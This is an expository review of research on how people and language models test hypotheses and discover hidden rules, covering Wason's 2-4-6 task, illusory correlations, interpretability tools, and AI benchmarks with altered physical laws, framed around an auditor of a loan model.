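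Set-ups that ran more incompatible tests also tended to solve more games, but running more of these tests doesn't explain the gains from thinking mode. Turning it on raised Qwen3-32B's success from 33% to 41%, while the share of its tests that were incompatible with its guess fell from one in three to about one in eight. The two smaller Qwen3 models also solved more games with fewer such tests with thinking on. Better first guesses don't explain the gains either, since the 14B and 32B models were right first time less often in thinking mode. Presumably they made better use of the answers they got.

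A low ratio isn't always a fault, for the reason Klayman and Ha gave. Some of the hidden rules are narrow, such as "all cube numbers", so a model that guesses "at least one odd number" can discover its mistake with positive tests. In *FALSIFYBENCH*, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) criticise Jhaveri and colleagues for not tracking how each guess relates to the true rule.

In their own version, which uses words, a player sees three items, such as "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis", and must work out that the rule is "animals". All three are vertebrates, so the first guess is usually too narrow, as in Wason's task. Almost all of the 12 models guessed too narrowly in more than half of the turns.

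Some newer models behaved very differently from those in the table. Only 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were positive, and it solved 75% of its games. Among the models without extended reasoning, 66% to 82% of tests were positive, and the best model solved 41% of its games. Two small reasoning models solved only 12% and 21%. The habit Wason found therefore varies among language models, and the strongest current ones may not share it.

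### Prompts and training that change the tests

Think-in-Opposites comes from research on people. *Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process* (Branchini, Burro and Bianchi, 2023) found that a short training session helped more people discover Wason's rule, and discover it sooner. People without the training were less likely to consider that the direction of the numbers might matter. A follow-up, *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025), found that a simple prompt nearly doubled the success rate, although people did not test more triples.

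The version for language models instructs them to pick a feature of the example, imagine a triple with the opposite feature, and test that triple. It also instructs them to test triples that contradict their current guess, so it is partly an instruction to run negative tests.

With Dual-Goal, a subtler method, the model must find a rule for each of two kinds of triple, called DAX and MED. Every triple that isn't DAX is MED. Klayman and Ha describe a 1980 experiment in which this relabelling greatly improved people's success at Wason's task, even though they ran fewer negative tests than usual. Participants treated MED as a second hypothesis and ran positive tests on it too, and a positive test of the MED rule serves as a negative test of the DAX rule.

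Jhaveri and colleagues report that the two prompts raised success from 42% to 56%. Those figures match the average over both prompts for the six set-ups in thinking mode. Across all eleven set-ups, success rose from about 32% to 39%.

Without thinking mode, Think-in-Opposites raised average success from 19% to 25%, but Dual-Goal lowered it to 13%, and neither prompt significantly changed the ratio of tests. Dual-Goal lowered Qwen3-32B's success the most, from 33% to 10%. The prompt evidently made this model's guessing worse, apart from any effect on its testing, because its first guess, made before any tests, was right in 23% of games with the plain prompt and in only 10% with Dual-Goal. That difference accounts for more than half of the fall in its success.

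Even for thinking models, the benefit depended on the rule. With Dual-Goal, QwQ-32B's success rate rose from 7% to 73% on rules about signs, such as "mixed signs", but fell from 76% to 52% on rules about number properties, such as "all prime numbers". All six thinking set-ups did better on sign rules, and four did worse on number-property rules. This is roughly what Klayman and Ha's analysis would predict, since several of the number-property rules are narrow and positive tests work well on narrow rules.

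The researchers also tried to train models to test this way without the special prompt. They recorded a model's tests under Think-in-Opposites, then trained a model to imitate those tests when given only the plain prompt. Qwen3-32B, trained on its own recorded tests, rose from 41% to 64%. Qwen3-8B rose from 21% to 35% when trained on its own tests, a gain that was not quite significant, and to 59% when trained on the larger model's tests.

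Qwen3-8B also improved after learning from the larger model's tests under the plain prompt, solving 44% of its games. But its ratio of incompatible to compatible tests rose only from 0.15 to 0.22, which was not a significant change. So a model can get much better at this game by imitating a stronger player without testing against its own guess noticeably more often.

Jhaveri and colleagues tested whether the training carried over to the Blicket test, which psychologists invented to study causal reasoning in children. Some objects, the "blickets", turn on a machine. The player has to work out which objects are blickets and whether the machine needs any of them, all of them or exactly one. Training Qwen3-32B only on number triples raised its score from 57% to 77%, but giving the untrained model a Think-in-Opposites prompt raised it to 86%. Three trained versions of Qwen3-8B improved by two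 to six percentage points, none of them significantly.

They also gave the models hard mathematics problems, with up to five more attempts after a wrong answer. Here the smaller model gained more, from 33% to 60% on one set of problems and from 30% to 40% on another. The larger model's gains were too small to be significant. This is encouraging, but the models were told when an answer was wrong, and an auditor with a plausible wrong rule usually isn't.

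### Why this is not a plausibility prior

None of this shows that people or models favour rules that make sense for a domain, because number triples hardly belong to one. Knowledge of the world doesn't make "increasing by two" a more sensible rule than "increasing".

The students' first guess came mainly from the example. With numbers from 1 to 100, there are 161,700 increasing triples, and only 96 of them increase by two. If the example were drawn at random from the triples that fit the rule, as in the number game, 2, 4, 6 would be nearly 1,700 times as probable under "increasing by two" as under "increasing". The narrow rule was therefore a reasonable guess, but the students were wrong to announce it after three or four tests that could not have refuted it.

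The students' expectations may have contributed to their failure. Wason considered whether they were reluctant to entertain a rule as trivial as "increasing", or whether they expected one right answer because they were used to number-series puzzles. He replied that, whatever they expected, their way of testing tended to keep them from finding the rule. That is fair, but it doesn't settle how much of the failure was due to their expectations and how much to their testing.

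One of Jhaveri and colleagues' checks comes close to separating the two. They gave the three Qwen3 models, in thinking mode, a list of 12 candidate rules and said that each was equally likely. With only four tests and five guesses, the models solved 69% to 79% of these games under the plain prompt, compared with 21% to 41% in the full game. The shorter game is much easier, since naming five different rules from the list at random would include the right one 42% of the time. Still, much of what looks like bad testing in the full game may be a failure to think of the right rule.

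Think-in-Opposites made little difference to success in this check. Qwen3-14B's ratio more than doubled, from 0.87 to 1.91, but its success rate stayed at 79%. Across models, prompts and starting triples, incompatible testing still correlated modestly with success (0.34).

A model that tries hard to disprove its own guesses can still fail by considering rules that are too arbitrary. The true rules in the word game are natural ones, such as "animals" and "food". Bertolazzi and colleagues found that when the stronger models failed, they had nearly always tried at least one guess about spelling, such as "all items start with the letter a". GPT-5.2-Chat did so in 92% of the games it lost. Perhaps it turned to spelling only because it was already stuck.

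The loan auditor from the earlier sections could have either fault without the other. Suppose the bank has 1,000 applicants, of whom 200 satisfy the income rule, 200 satisfy the residence rule, and 150 satisfy both. The two rules still give the same decision on 90% of applications. An auditor who believes the bank uses the income rule and tests only high earners will see a refusal 25% of the time. One who tests only low earners will see an unexpected approval about 6% of the time. After each tests ten applicants drawn at random from their group, the first auditor has a 94% chance of having seen at least one result that refutes the guess, and the second has a 48% chance.

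Positive testing is the faster way to refute the income rule here. If the auditor sees high earners refused and still believes in the rule, the likely reason is a plausibility prior so strong that they blame the refusals on typing errors or hidden debts.

Positive testing becomes dangerous once the auditor revises the guess to account for the refusals. They may keep income, because everyone knows that lenders care about it, and decide that the model requires both a good income and three years at the address. This guess is too narrow, just like "increasing by two". Every applicant who satisfies it gets a loan, so no positive test can refute it. To find out that income is irrelevant, the auditor has to submit an applicant whom they expect the bank to refuse, such as someone who earns 28,000 and has spent twelve years in the same flat.

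## How expectations shape what people find in data

Psychologists can use handwriting, patients' drawings and balloons to study plausibility priors because, unlike number triples, these are things people already have ideas about. In these experiments, researchers give people a set of cases and ask which things go together. People can't choose which cases to test, so a poor choice of tests can't explain their wrong answers.

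### Links that were not in the data

In the Draw-a-Person test, a patient draws people and a clinician infers the patient's personality and symptoms from the drawings. *Illusory Correlation* (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015) describes how the psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman investigated this test in 1967. The Chapmans first asked clinicians which features of a drawing go with which characteristics. About 91% said that odd eyes indicate suspiciousness, and 82% said that a large or emphasised head indicates intelligence. Many earlier studies had failed to find such links.

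The Chapmans then showed students a set of drawings, each with two statements about the symptoms of the person who had supposedly made it, for example that he was suspicious of other people. They had distributed the statements so that no symptom was correlated with any feature of the drawings. The students, who didn't know the test, reported the same links as the clinicians. Psychologists call this an illusory correlation. The term also covers correlations that people overestimate and ones that actually run in the opposite direction.

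King and Koehler (2000), in *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference*, note that the effect was just as strong when students went through the drawings on three consecutive days, and when they could study each drawing for as long as they liked.

One weakness of the Chapmans' method was that they asked students to name the features that had gone with each symptom, which implied that there were some. King and Koehler avoided this in their experiment on graphology, the practice of reading personality from handwriting. They collected 40 handwriting samples, all copies of the same cooking recipe, and matched each at random with an invented personality profile. They warned their 78 students that some or all of the handwriting features might predict nothing, and told them to go only by the 40 cases. After 15 minutes the students gave the cases back and rated 84 possible links from memory,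 such as whether people with small handwriting tended to be modest or egotistical.

King and Koehler focused mainly on six links that graphologists believe in. On average, the students reported seeing all six. Half of the students worked from a version in which every personality score was reversed, so any accidental link in one version ran in the opposite direction in the other. The average ratings from the two versions still correlated at 0.83, so the students' impressions depended very little on the cases they saw.

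A separate group of 80 students, who didn't know that the study was about handwriting, rated pairs of words, such as "fast" and "impulsive", for similarity in meaning. Those ratings explained 47% of the variation in the pooled judgments about handwriting. The real correlations explained about 2% in one version and almost none in the other.

The idea that large handwriting belongs to people with large egos was a much worse prior than the loan auditor's. Lenders do tend to care about income, while the handwriting idea rests on little more than a pun. But both ideas feel like common sense, so an auditor may not ask where either one came from.

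### Data that contradict the expectation

The students may have seen no links but felt silly answering "unrelated" 84 times, so they gave answers that sounded right. To rule this out, King and Koehler gave 58 new students cases that contained four real links, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98. For each student, two of the links ran in the expected direction and two ran the opposite way. For example, large handwriting might go with modesty.

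The table gives the average ratings for these four pairs, with the first experiment's results in the middle column. The scale runs from −4 to 4, and positive numbers mean that students reported the link graphologists claim. If students had relied only on the data, the ratings in the middle column would be zero, and those in the last column would be as far below zero as those in the first are above it.

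| Expected link | Data fit it | No link in the data | Data contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large writing, egotistical | 1.93 | 1.30 | −0.50 |
| Expansive writing, extroverted | 1.90 | 0.85 | −0.12 |
| Ascending writing, optimistic | 1.04 | 0.76 | −0.02 |
| Fast writing, impulsive | 1.97 | 1.65 | 1.57 |

King and Koehler conclude that students could generally tell which way a contrary link ran but underestimated its strength, except for writing speed. Their results seem less encouraging than that about whether strong data correct people. For two of the four pairs, a nearly perfect contrary correlation did little more than cancel the expectation. For speed, students reported the opposite of the actual correlation. Speed had the strongest association in meaning and was one of the harder features to judge by eye, which made it easier for students to see what they expected.

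A prior alone can't justify these ratings. If each case favoured the contrary link by 9 to 1, seven cases would be enough to overturn prior odds of a million to one against it, and the students saw 40. But they had about 22 seconds per case and had to track 42 combinations of handwriting and personality. Someone who loses track of a link and has to rate it anyway may reasonably fall back on what they already believed. They would have missed the evidence rather than rejected it, though their report would be wrong either way.

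### One set of pictures, different rules

The contrary links in the handwriting study were the exact reverse of what people expected. Wisniewski and Medin (1994), in *On the Interaction of Theory and Data in Concept-Learning*, came closer to the ordinary situation of an auditor, who has a file of decisions that several rules fit. They kept the data the same and changed only what people believed the data were about.

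*The Time-Course of the Use of Background Knowledge in Perceptual Categorization* (Palmeri and Blalock, 1999) describes a study in which people saw twelve drawings by children, in two groups of six, and had to write a rule that would sort them. Some read that creative children had made one group and noncreative children the other. Others saw only the labels "group 1" and "group 2". Those with the neutral labels wrote rules about visible details, such as figures that stand straight with their arms out. Those with the meaningful labels wrote that the children had paid more attention to clothing or shown more positive emotion.

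Either kind of rule could separate the two groups of drawings. One group was more detailed and the other more unusual, and the researchers had also altered the pictures so that simple features, such as a collar or tie, distinguished the groups. Both sets of people then sorted 16 new drawings, some of which combined the simple features of one group with the general character of the other. The two sets of people tended to sort these mixed drawings in opposite ways.

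Wisniewski and Medin assigned the labels to the groups at random, so the word "creative" carried no information about who drew what. In pilot studies, people expected creative children's drawings to be either more detailed or more unusual, so either group could pass for the creative one. Similarly, an auditor who hears that a model measures creditworthiness could easily describe its decisions in terms of ability to repay, while an auditor who knows it only as "model A" might go through the fields on the form.

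Palmeri and Blalock repeated the experiment with 60 students and made half of them sort the drawings within half a second. Hurrying had a relatively large effect on students given neutral labels but little on those given meaningful ones. This suggests that knowledge affects which features people pick out before they start to reason about them. If so, it would help explain why the Chapmans' students did no better with extra time.

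Unlike the task with the labeled drawings, Michael Pazzani's balloon experiment had a right answer. In *The Influence of Prior Knowledge on Concept Acquisition* (1990), he showed 88 students photographs of an adult or a child either stretching a balloon or dipping it in water. The balloon was yellow or purple and small or large. The students made a prediction about each photograph, then turned the page to see the answer, until they got six in a row right or reached 50 pages.

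Pazzani asked half of the students to predict whether the person would manage to inflate the balloon, and the other half to predict whether the page was an "alpha", a meaningless label. The hidden rule was either "an adult, or a stretched balloon", which is natural for inflating balloons, or "small and yellow", which is arbitrary. The table gives the average page on which students made their last mistake.

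| Hidden rule | "Is it an alpha?" | "Will it inflate?" |
|---|---|---|
| Small and yellow | 18.0 | 29.1 |
| Adult or stretched | 30.8 | 9.4 |

The "alpha" column shows how hard each rule is when knowledge doesn't help. There, people found "or" rules harder than "and" rules, as they usually do. Knowing about balloons reversed the order. People who had that knowledge needed 21.4 fewer pages for the natural rule and 11.1 more for the arbitrary one, although the increase falls just short of the 11.8 needed for significance in Pazzani's test.

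Pazzani's experiment is the human study closest to the loan audit, and on balance its results favour using prior knowledge. On his figures, knowledge would save students time overall if more than about a third of the rules they might face were natural. Palmeri and Blalock cite four further studies in which background knowledge made new categories easier to learn. But Pazzani's students, unlike most auditors, learned of every mistake as soon as they made it.

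### People who inspect models with tools

A strong objection to the handwriting study is that a competent auditor would calculate a correlation with software instead of estimating it from memory. A spreadsheet would immediately find a correlation of 0.98 between handwriting and modesty, whatever its user expected. The same objection applies to any model that takes a short list of fields. But the auditor still has to interpret the output, and may have to specify what to look for.

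In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave eleven data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, along with one of two popular tools for explaining such models. The researchers had planted several faults in the data. For example, they had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, so the model's predictions spiked at that age. Only four of the eleven expressed any doubt about the spike. Another saw it and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

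In this case, the tool did reveal an arbitrary rule, that being 38 raises a person's predicted income, but the data scientist accepted it without asking why. So even when expectations don't keep people from seeing an arbitrary rule, people sometimes find a way to make it seem natural.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw the tools' real charts. The rest saw charts with the field names rearranged so that the least important field appeared to be the most important. People who saw the altered charts were significantly less confident that the model was reasonable. But they were no less confident in the explanations, no more likely to voice suspicions, and rated the model about as ready for use. Those who were uneasy apparently blamed the model, although the fault was only in the chart.

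These results are better evidence that people trust tools too much than that they prefer natural rules. To test for a plausibility prior, the researchers would have needed another group that saw false but plausible charts. In *Sensible AI*, Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022) propose that people who have plausible explanations are not inclined to search for the accurate one, which would apply to such a group. They take this idea from the organisational theorist Karl Weick and offer it as a claim for others to test.

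Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the problem of knowing what to look for. They trained image models to rely on cues unrelated to the task. One model, which estimated a child's age from hand X-rays, learned to use a hospital tag that the researchers had pasted onto every training image of a child before puberty. Other models learned to rely on a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

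Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 whether to deploy a model that recognised dog breeds. Only some of them knew which false cues the model might be using. When people saw no explanation, the median rating for a model that relied on a false cue was 4. Among people who didn't know about the cues, each of three kinds of explanation lowered the median to 3. Among those who did know, the median was 2 with one kind of explanation and 3 with the other two.

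The paper concludes that none of the methods works when the user doesn't already suspect the cue. That is a little harsh, since the drop in rating from 4 to 3 was statistically significant. But 3 is the midpoint of the scale, not a clear rejection, and one method lowered the rating of sound models just as much.

Concept activation, the method that did best, measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user supplies. A user who suspects the tag can test for it, but one who hasn't thought of it will test for medically sensible concepts. Adebayo and colleagues found that the results for those concepts looked much the same whether or not the model relied on the tag. The method can't solve the problem of a rule missing from the auditor's list, because the user has to write the list.

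Even a correct suspicion isn't always enough to identify the hidden rule. Heat maps are meant to explain a model's decision by highlighting the parts of an image that mattered. Adebayo and colleagues compared heat maps of dog pictures with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. For the simplest method, the similarity was 0.71 when the model relied on the tag and 0.76 when it ignored it, so an auditor who suspected the tag would have seen that suspicion confirmed either way. When the hidden cue was a blurred background instead, all the heat-map methods did badly, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

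Researchers disagree somewhat about how general this failure is. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score explanation methods on cues that the user doesn't know about, and concludes that some methods may be effective. A method could pass such a test and still fail in practice, because a person has to notice what it reveals and believe it.

### Whether training protects auditors

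King and Koehler acknowledge that they tested no trained graphologists. Their participants were students with 15 minutes and no stake in the answer, so they are a poor stand-in for professional auditors. But the Chapmans' work gives little reason to expect professionals to do better, since its clinicians held the same false beliefs as its students despite years of seeing patients.

Watts and colleagues describe a more direct comparison, which Dowling and Graham published in 1976. People studied statements about behaviour, such as "sleeps whenever possible", alongside the scales of a well-known personality questionnaire. No statement appeared more often with one scale than with another. Undergraduates still reported links for six of the ten statements. Graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire, which had presumably taught them what to expect, reported links for nine.

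Training in machine learning may have the opposite effect, because it teaches people how models go wrong. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, people with more experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and the correlations between experience and confidence were weak. Still, it is reasonable to separate knowledge of lending, which helps an auditor judge what a sensible rule would be, from knowledge of models, which gives an auditor reasons to doubt that the model follows it.

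In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists examine a model that predicted who survived the sinking of the Titanic. All had SHAP, a tool that scores how much each field contributed to a prediction. The experts began with their own hypotheses and used SHAP to check them. Many stopped consulting particular charts once they felt they understood enough, and one described trying to "justify it against my intuition". When something looked wrong, several blamed SHAP for faults in the data or the model, and only two traced the faults correctly.

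The novices studied the charts closely and based their account of the model on them. They then averaged 80.9% correct on ten questions about the model's outputs, against 74.2% for the experts, and the two groups were about equally confident. With so few participants, the gap could easily be due to chance. The study also had no planted rule for participants to miss, and they were all between 21 and 30, so the "experts" were not veteran auditors. Still, the study suggests that experience can make people more sceptical of a tool but no more sceptical of their own first idea.

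The novices' openness also had a drawback. One of them misread a chart as showing that men on the Titanic were more likely to survive than women, decided that an individual case agreed, and moved on. Women were far more likely to survive, and someone who expected that would probably have looked at the chart again.

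## AI investigators and rules that defy domain knowledge

A language model brings more domain knowledge to an audit than most people do, since it was trained on text about lending, medicine and physics. It is hard to test whether that knowledge leads it to the wrong rule, because a model that misses an arbitrary rule may have failed only because the puzzle was difficult.

### An experiment with four cells

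To separate the two explanations, researchers could cross two kinds of rule with two kinds of field name. They would train one loan model on the income rule and another on the equally simple residence rule. An AI auditor would see each model's decisions twice, once with the real field names and once with the fields renamed "field 1", "field 2" and so on. These invented results show what a plausibility prior would look like:

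| How often the auditor finds the rule | Real field names | Anonymised names |
|---|---|---|
| Income rule (natural) | 90% | 70% |
| Residence rule (arbitrary) | 50% | 70% |

Without names, the two rules are the same puzzle, so the 70% measures only its difficulty. Names help the auditor find the income rule but make the residence rule harder to find, and the drop from 70% to 50% measures the harm done by the prior. If the residence rule were merely harder, the auditor would do badly on it with or without names, and if names merely made the file easier to read, they would help with both rules. If a prior is misleading the auditor, its wrong answers should also mostly be sensible rules such as income.

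Pazzani's balloon experiment used this design with human investigators. No published study appears to have run all four conditions with an AI that has to state a hidden rule.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, came closest to testing how AI investigators handle rules that defy domain knowledge. They gave five language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, a few rows of real scientific data and asked them to predict the missing number in a new row. The columns had their correct names, no names, each other's names, or names from an unrelated domain. They scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

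With five example rows, correct column names raised the median R² by 0.343 compared with no names. Shuffling the names among the columns raised it by only 0.046, and using names from an unrelated domain lowered it by 0.063.

This nearly fills the four cells. Shuffling the names turns a natural relation into an arbitrary one, and without names the original and shuffled data contain the same numbers. So names helped a great deal when they fitted the data and did almost no harm when they didn't. But the models may have had a clue that something was wrong, because a shuffled name often doesn't suit its values, as with an "age" of 40,000. The loan auditor gets no such clue, since every field on the form contains what its name suggests.

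Ma and colleagues also built 25 tasks from physical formulas in which only the names of the inputs could guide the models. For example, pressure is force divided by area, but if force and area are equal in every example, the answer is always 1 and the examples can't show which input to divide by which. On these tasks the models followed the names, and swapping the two names reversed their predictions. As the researchers added examples that contradicted the names, the models moved towards the examples. Four of the five did so in a way consistent with Bayes' rule, which is how an auditor with a plausibility prior ought to behave. Unlike an auditor, though, a model that predicts a number doesn't have to commit to one rule.

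Removing names may not remove the prior. In *ADVENT* (2026), a language model given data on poker hands, with suit and rank relabelled X1 and X2, immediately recognised poker. It did not when the researchers disguised each hand as a train and each card as a car. An AI auditor given values like 55,000 and 12 next to a yes or a no might likewise guess that they describe loans. The experiment would then understate how much the prior misleads the auditor.

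### What happens when the names disappear

Other studies cover only half of the design. In *PhysGym*, Chen, Piękos and colleagues (2025) asked three models to find the equations behind 97 physics problems by running up to 100 simulated experiments on each. All the equations followed real physics. They first removed the description of the situation, then the descriptions of the variables, and finally the variables' names. Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate fell from 66% with all this information to 49%, 36% and 31% after each successive removal.

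Much of this has little to do with discovery, because a model with the full description can in principle derive the equation from textbook physics without any experiments. The last step, which changed only the names, lowered the three models' scores by 4 to 9 percentage points. The models also solved some problems only when they had less information. The extra information may have misled them, or they may have been luckier on that attempt.

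*Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) removed the variable names from questions about cause and effect. A question might give probabilities about smoking, tar deposits and cancer and ask whether smoking makes cancer more likely. The anonymised version has the same numbers but calls the variables X1, X2 and X3.

On questions about the effects of interventions, the average accuracy of five small models fell from 61.8% to 54.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Nine larger models lost 6.7 points on average. The small models' accuracy barely changed on questions that had used nonsense words from the start, and it fell most on topics where people have strong expectations, such as vaccines (21.3 points) and smoking (12.1 points).

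The numbers in each question are enough to answer it, so the models were evidently relying on what they already knew about vaccines. But they had to answer yes or no at once, and a model with time to calculate might rely on that knowledge less. *Caliper* also doesn't isolate questions whose correct answer defies common sense, which would show whether relying on prior knowledge lowers accuracy. One result hints that it might, since accuracy on questions about water rose by 8.8 points without the names. Yu and Zhou attribute this to weak expectations about water, but weak expectations should leave accuracy unchanged.

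The larger models lost much more, 29.6 and 18.0 points, on two other question sets, which test common sense. In these questions, the researchers replaced every noun with a placeholder such as X1. Nobody can tell whether a dropped X1 will break without knowing whether it is a glass or a cushion, so most of that loss probably comes from missing information.

*HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested arbitrary rules instead. In its text game, the player reads accounts of past battles and works out which weapon defeats which guardian. In one version, the guardian's class determines the weapon's size and the guardian's role determines its colour. The names were either fantasy terms such as "dragon-blooded" or nonsense such as "krev_A", and models did almost equally well with both. However, names can mislead an investigator only if they suggest a rival rule, and hardly anyone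 expects a ranger to be vulnerable to one size of weapon rather than another.

### Random rules over named fields

The rules in *Pando* are random, but the fields include a car's colour and horsepower, and these names could easily suggest a different rule. Zhong and colleagues trained 720 models from Gemma 2, a small Google model, with 20 for each combination of scenario (three), kind of explanation (three) and number of fields in the rule (one to four).

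The auditor, GPT-5.1, saw ten randomly chosen inputs with the model's answers and wrote a rule in words. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to 90 other inputs, and the auditor's accuracy was the share of those inputs on which GPT-4.1's answer matched the model's. The F1 score for naming the right fields combines precision (the share of named fields that are right) and recall (the share of right fields that are named).

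The baseline is a search program that ignores what the fields mean. It samples decision trees that fit the ten answers and predicts each new input by a vote among them. The table gives the results for the 240 models that had no training in explaining themselves.

| Fields in the rule | AI accuracy | Search accuracy | AI F1 | Search F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 94.4% | 97.3% | 92.5% | 93.0% |
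| Two | 83.9% | 86.6% | 75.5% | 76.2% |
| Three | 64.5% | 66.2% | 44.5% | 57.8% |
| Four | 57.2% | 58.2% | 34.0% | 45.0% |
| Average | 75.0% | 77.1% | 61.6% | 68.0% |

A program with no knowledge of cars was 2.1 points more accurate than GPT-5.1, a gap smaller than the margin of error on either average. GPT-5.1's knowledge may have lowered its accuracy, but the program also had a big advantage. It considered only decision trees, the kind of rule that the researchers had planted, while GPT-5.1 could propose anything it could put into words.

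The gap in naming fields is larger, and nearly all of it comes from rules with three or four fields. A plausibility prior would produce this pattern, since many such rules fit the ten answers and expectations can have more influence on which one is chosen. But difficulty alone would produce it too, because a program can check far more trees against ten examples than a language model can by reasoning in words.

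Zhong and colleagues didn't sort their rules by how natural they were, but some of the randomly drawn rules must be more sensible than others. They have released all the models, so someone could rate the rules, rename the fields in the records the auditor sees, and run the missing experiment.

For the models trained to explain themselves, the researchers forced each reply to continue after "yes, because" or "no, because" and showed the auditor the result. True explanations raised the auditor's accuracy from 73.0% to 81.8%. Misleading ones lowered accuracy from 75.0% to 73.1% and F1 from 64.2% to 56.2%. The auditor mentioned fields from the false explanation 21.8% of the time, compared with 15.2% by chance. These explanations cited fields from another random rule, so they were false but not especially plausible. A false explanation that made sense for the domain might have misled the auditor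 more.

The most useful aid was gradient attribution, which estimates how much a small change in the model's internal representation of each field would shift its answer. In models without explanations, the best version raised accuracy from 75.0% to 79.7% and F1 from 61.6% to 78.4%. It worked almost as well on the models with misleading explanations. GPT-5.1 evidently named arbitrary fields when a tool pointed to them, so its expectations can't have been very strong.

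Most other ways of reading the models' internals made little difference. Zhong and colleagues found that the scores from several of them depended more on which field was being described than on whether the model used it. Such a tool shows an auditor which fields the model has read, but not which ones determine its decision. The researchers also let an AI agent try to improve the auditor for about 25 hours. After 78 experiments, it had gained only one or two points of accuracy over the best gradient method.

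### Altered laws of physics

Physics is a harder test because language models have learned its laws so well. Several teams have built simulated worlds with altered laws, such as gravity that weakens with distance to the power of 1.5 instead of the square of distance, and asked models to work them out by experiment.

An altered law resembles the loan model's hidden rule in that the inputs have familiar meanings and domain knowledge suggests the wrong answer. But physicists have much better grounds for expecting gravity to follow Newton's law than an auditor has for expecting a lender's model to use income. The real law is also a good starting point for finding the altered one, because the two usually differ by a few changes, whereas knowing about income doesn't help anyone find the residence rule.

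Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *NewtonBench*, made 108 altered laws from 12 real ones. They presented each law alone and inside two larger systems that also involve other equations, which the model knows. The best of the 11 models, GPT-5, found the right form of the law in 75.9% of the 324 tasks. Its results by difficulty were:

| Altered law | Law alone | Simple system | Complex system |
|---|---|---|---|
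| Easy | 90.3% | 92.4% | 72.9% |
| Medium | 90.3% | 81.9% | 63.2% |
| Hard | 87.5% | 64.6% | 40.3% |

The easy laws in *NewtonBench* are one or two changes away from the real law, and the hard ones are between three and six changes away. The hard laws are therefore both stranger and more complicated, as *NewtonBench* acknowledges in a footnote, so a lower score on them wouldn't show which difference caused it. But GPT-5 scored almost as well on the hard laws as on the easy ones when it studied each law alone. Its success on the hard laws dropped from 87.5% to 40.3% when they were part of a complex system, though they were no stranger there. The drop seems to come from the added difficulty, unless GPT-5 fell back on familiar laws when the evidence became harder to interpret. The scores can't rule that out, and *NewtonBench* has no unaltered laws for comparison.

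*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) has 22 odder worlds, in which the investigator releases particles and records how they move. To pass, it has to predict new movements accurately and explain the physics correctly. The strongest of 11 models passed about half of the worlds. The models consistently failed on worlds with hidden features, such as invisible particles or an extra dimension.

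An investigator might well never think of invisible particles, and then the true law would be missing from its candidates. But inferring something invisible from noisy measurements is hard for anyone. The instructions also warn that the laws of physics may differ from ours, which should weaken any prior in favour of ordinary physics.

### Real and altered laws compared

Researchers need to run the same task with the real law to measure the effect of altering it. In *SCIGAME*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) built such pairs for 20 classic laws and for 24 relations from papers published between April and September 2026. In one version of the task, the model gets a formula that combines the real and altered laws and has to find out how a hidden switch between them is set. In the open version, it gets no candidate laws.

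The table gives success rates for the classic laws after four observations that the researchers chose. To succeed, a model had to make accurate predictions and submit exactly the right formula.

| Model | Both laws listed: real | Both laws listed: altered | Open: real | Open: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82% | 88% | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 97% | 65% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95% | 95% | 63% | 0% |
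| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93% | 85% | 60% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 40% | 55% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 92% | 48% | 53% | 0% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 82% | 38% | 48% | 0% |
| K2-Horizon | 78% | 37% | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 37% | 2% | 18% | 0% |

In the open version, no model found any of the altered laws. Zhao and colleagues conclude that familiar priors hurt, which may be true, but the open version doesn't establish it. Four observations are rarely enough to determine a formula of unknown form, but they can confirm one the model remembers. So knowledge of physics explains the successes on real laws but didn't necessarily cause the failures on altered ones. A model that knew no physics would presumably score zero on both. To show that the knowledge does harm, researchers would have to remove the names and find that models got better at the altered laws.

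The altered laws are also harder in themselves. Zhao and colleagues made them by changing exponents, adding mathematical functions and making inputs interact. On the 2026 relations, which were too recent for the models to have memorised, GPT-6 Astra found 20.8% of the real ones and only 9.7% of the altered ones. Memory can't explain that gap. (It isn't a measure of the difficulty of the altered classic laws, because the researchers altered the two collections in different ways.)

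GPT-6 Astra's mistakes also don't look much like the loan auditor's. In 48% of its failures, it hadn't recovered the exact equation. The researchers observe that strong models tend to fit polynomials to the data, whereas a model that trusted its prior too much would have submitted the textbook law.

The results with both laws listed are better evidence of a prior. The four strongest models did about as well on altered laws as on real ones, but GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell from 90% to 40%, and the other weak models had similar gaps. Difficulty explains these gaps less well, because a single observation can often settle which law is right, and the calculation is much the same either way, though the altered formula is somewhat more complicated. Most likely, weaker models make mistakes in the calculation and fall back on the law they know.

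The results on the 2026 relations support this reading. Luna had no familiar law to rely on for these, and the gap shrank from 50 points to 11, though its overall success rate was also much lower. Luna's failures on the classic laws are probably the closest any of these benchmarks comes to showing an AI investigator report the plausible rule when the data support a different one. The strongest models mostly avoid this error when the right answer is listed for them.

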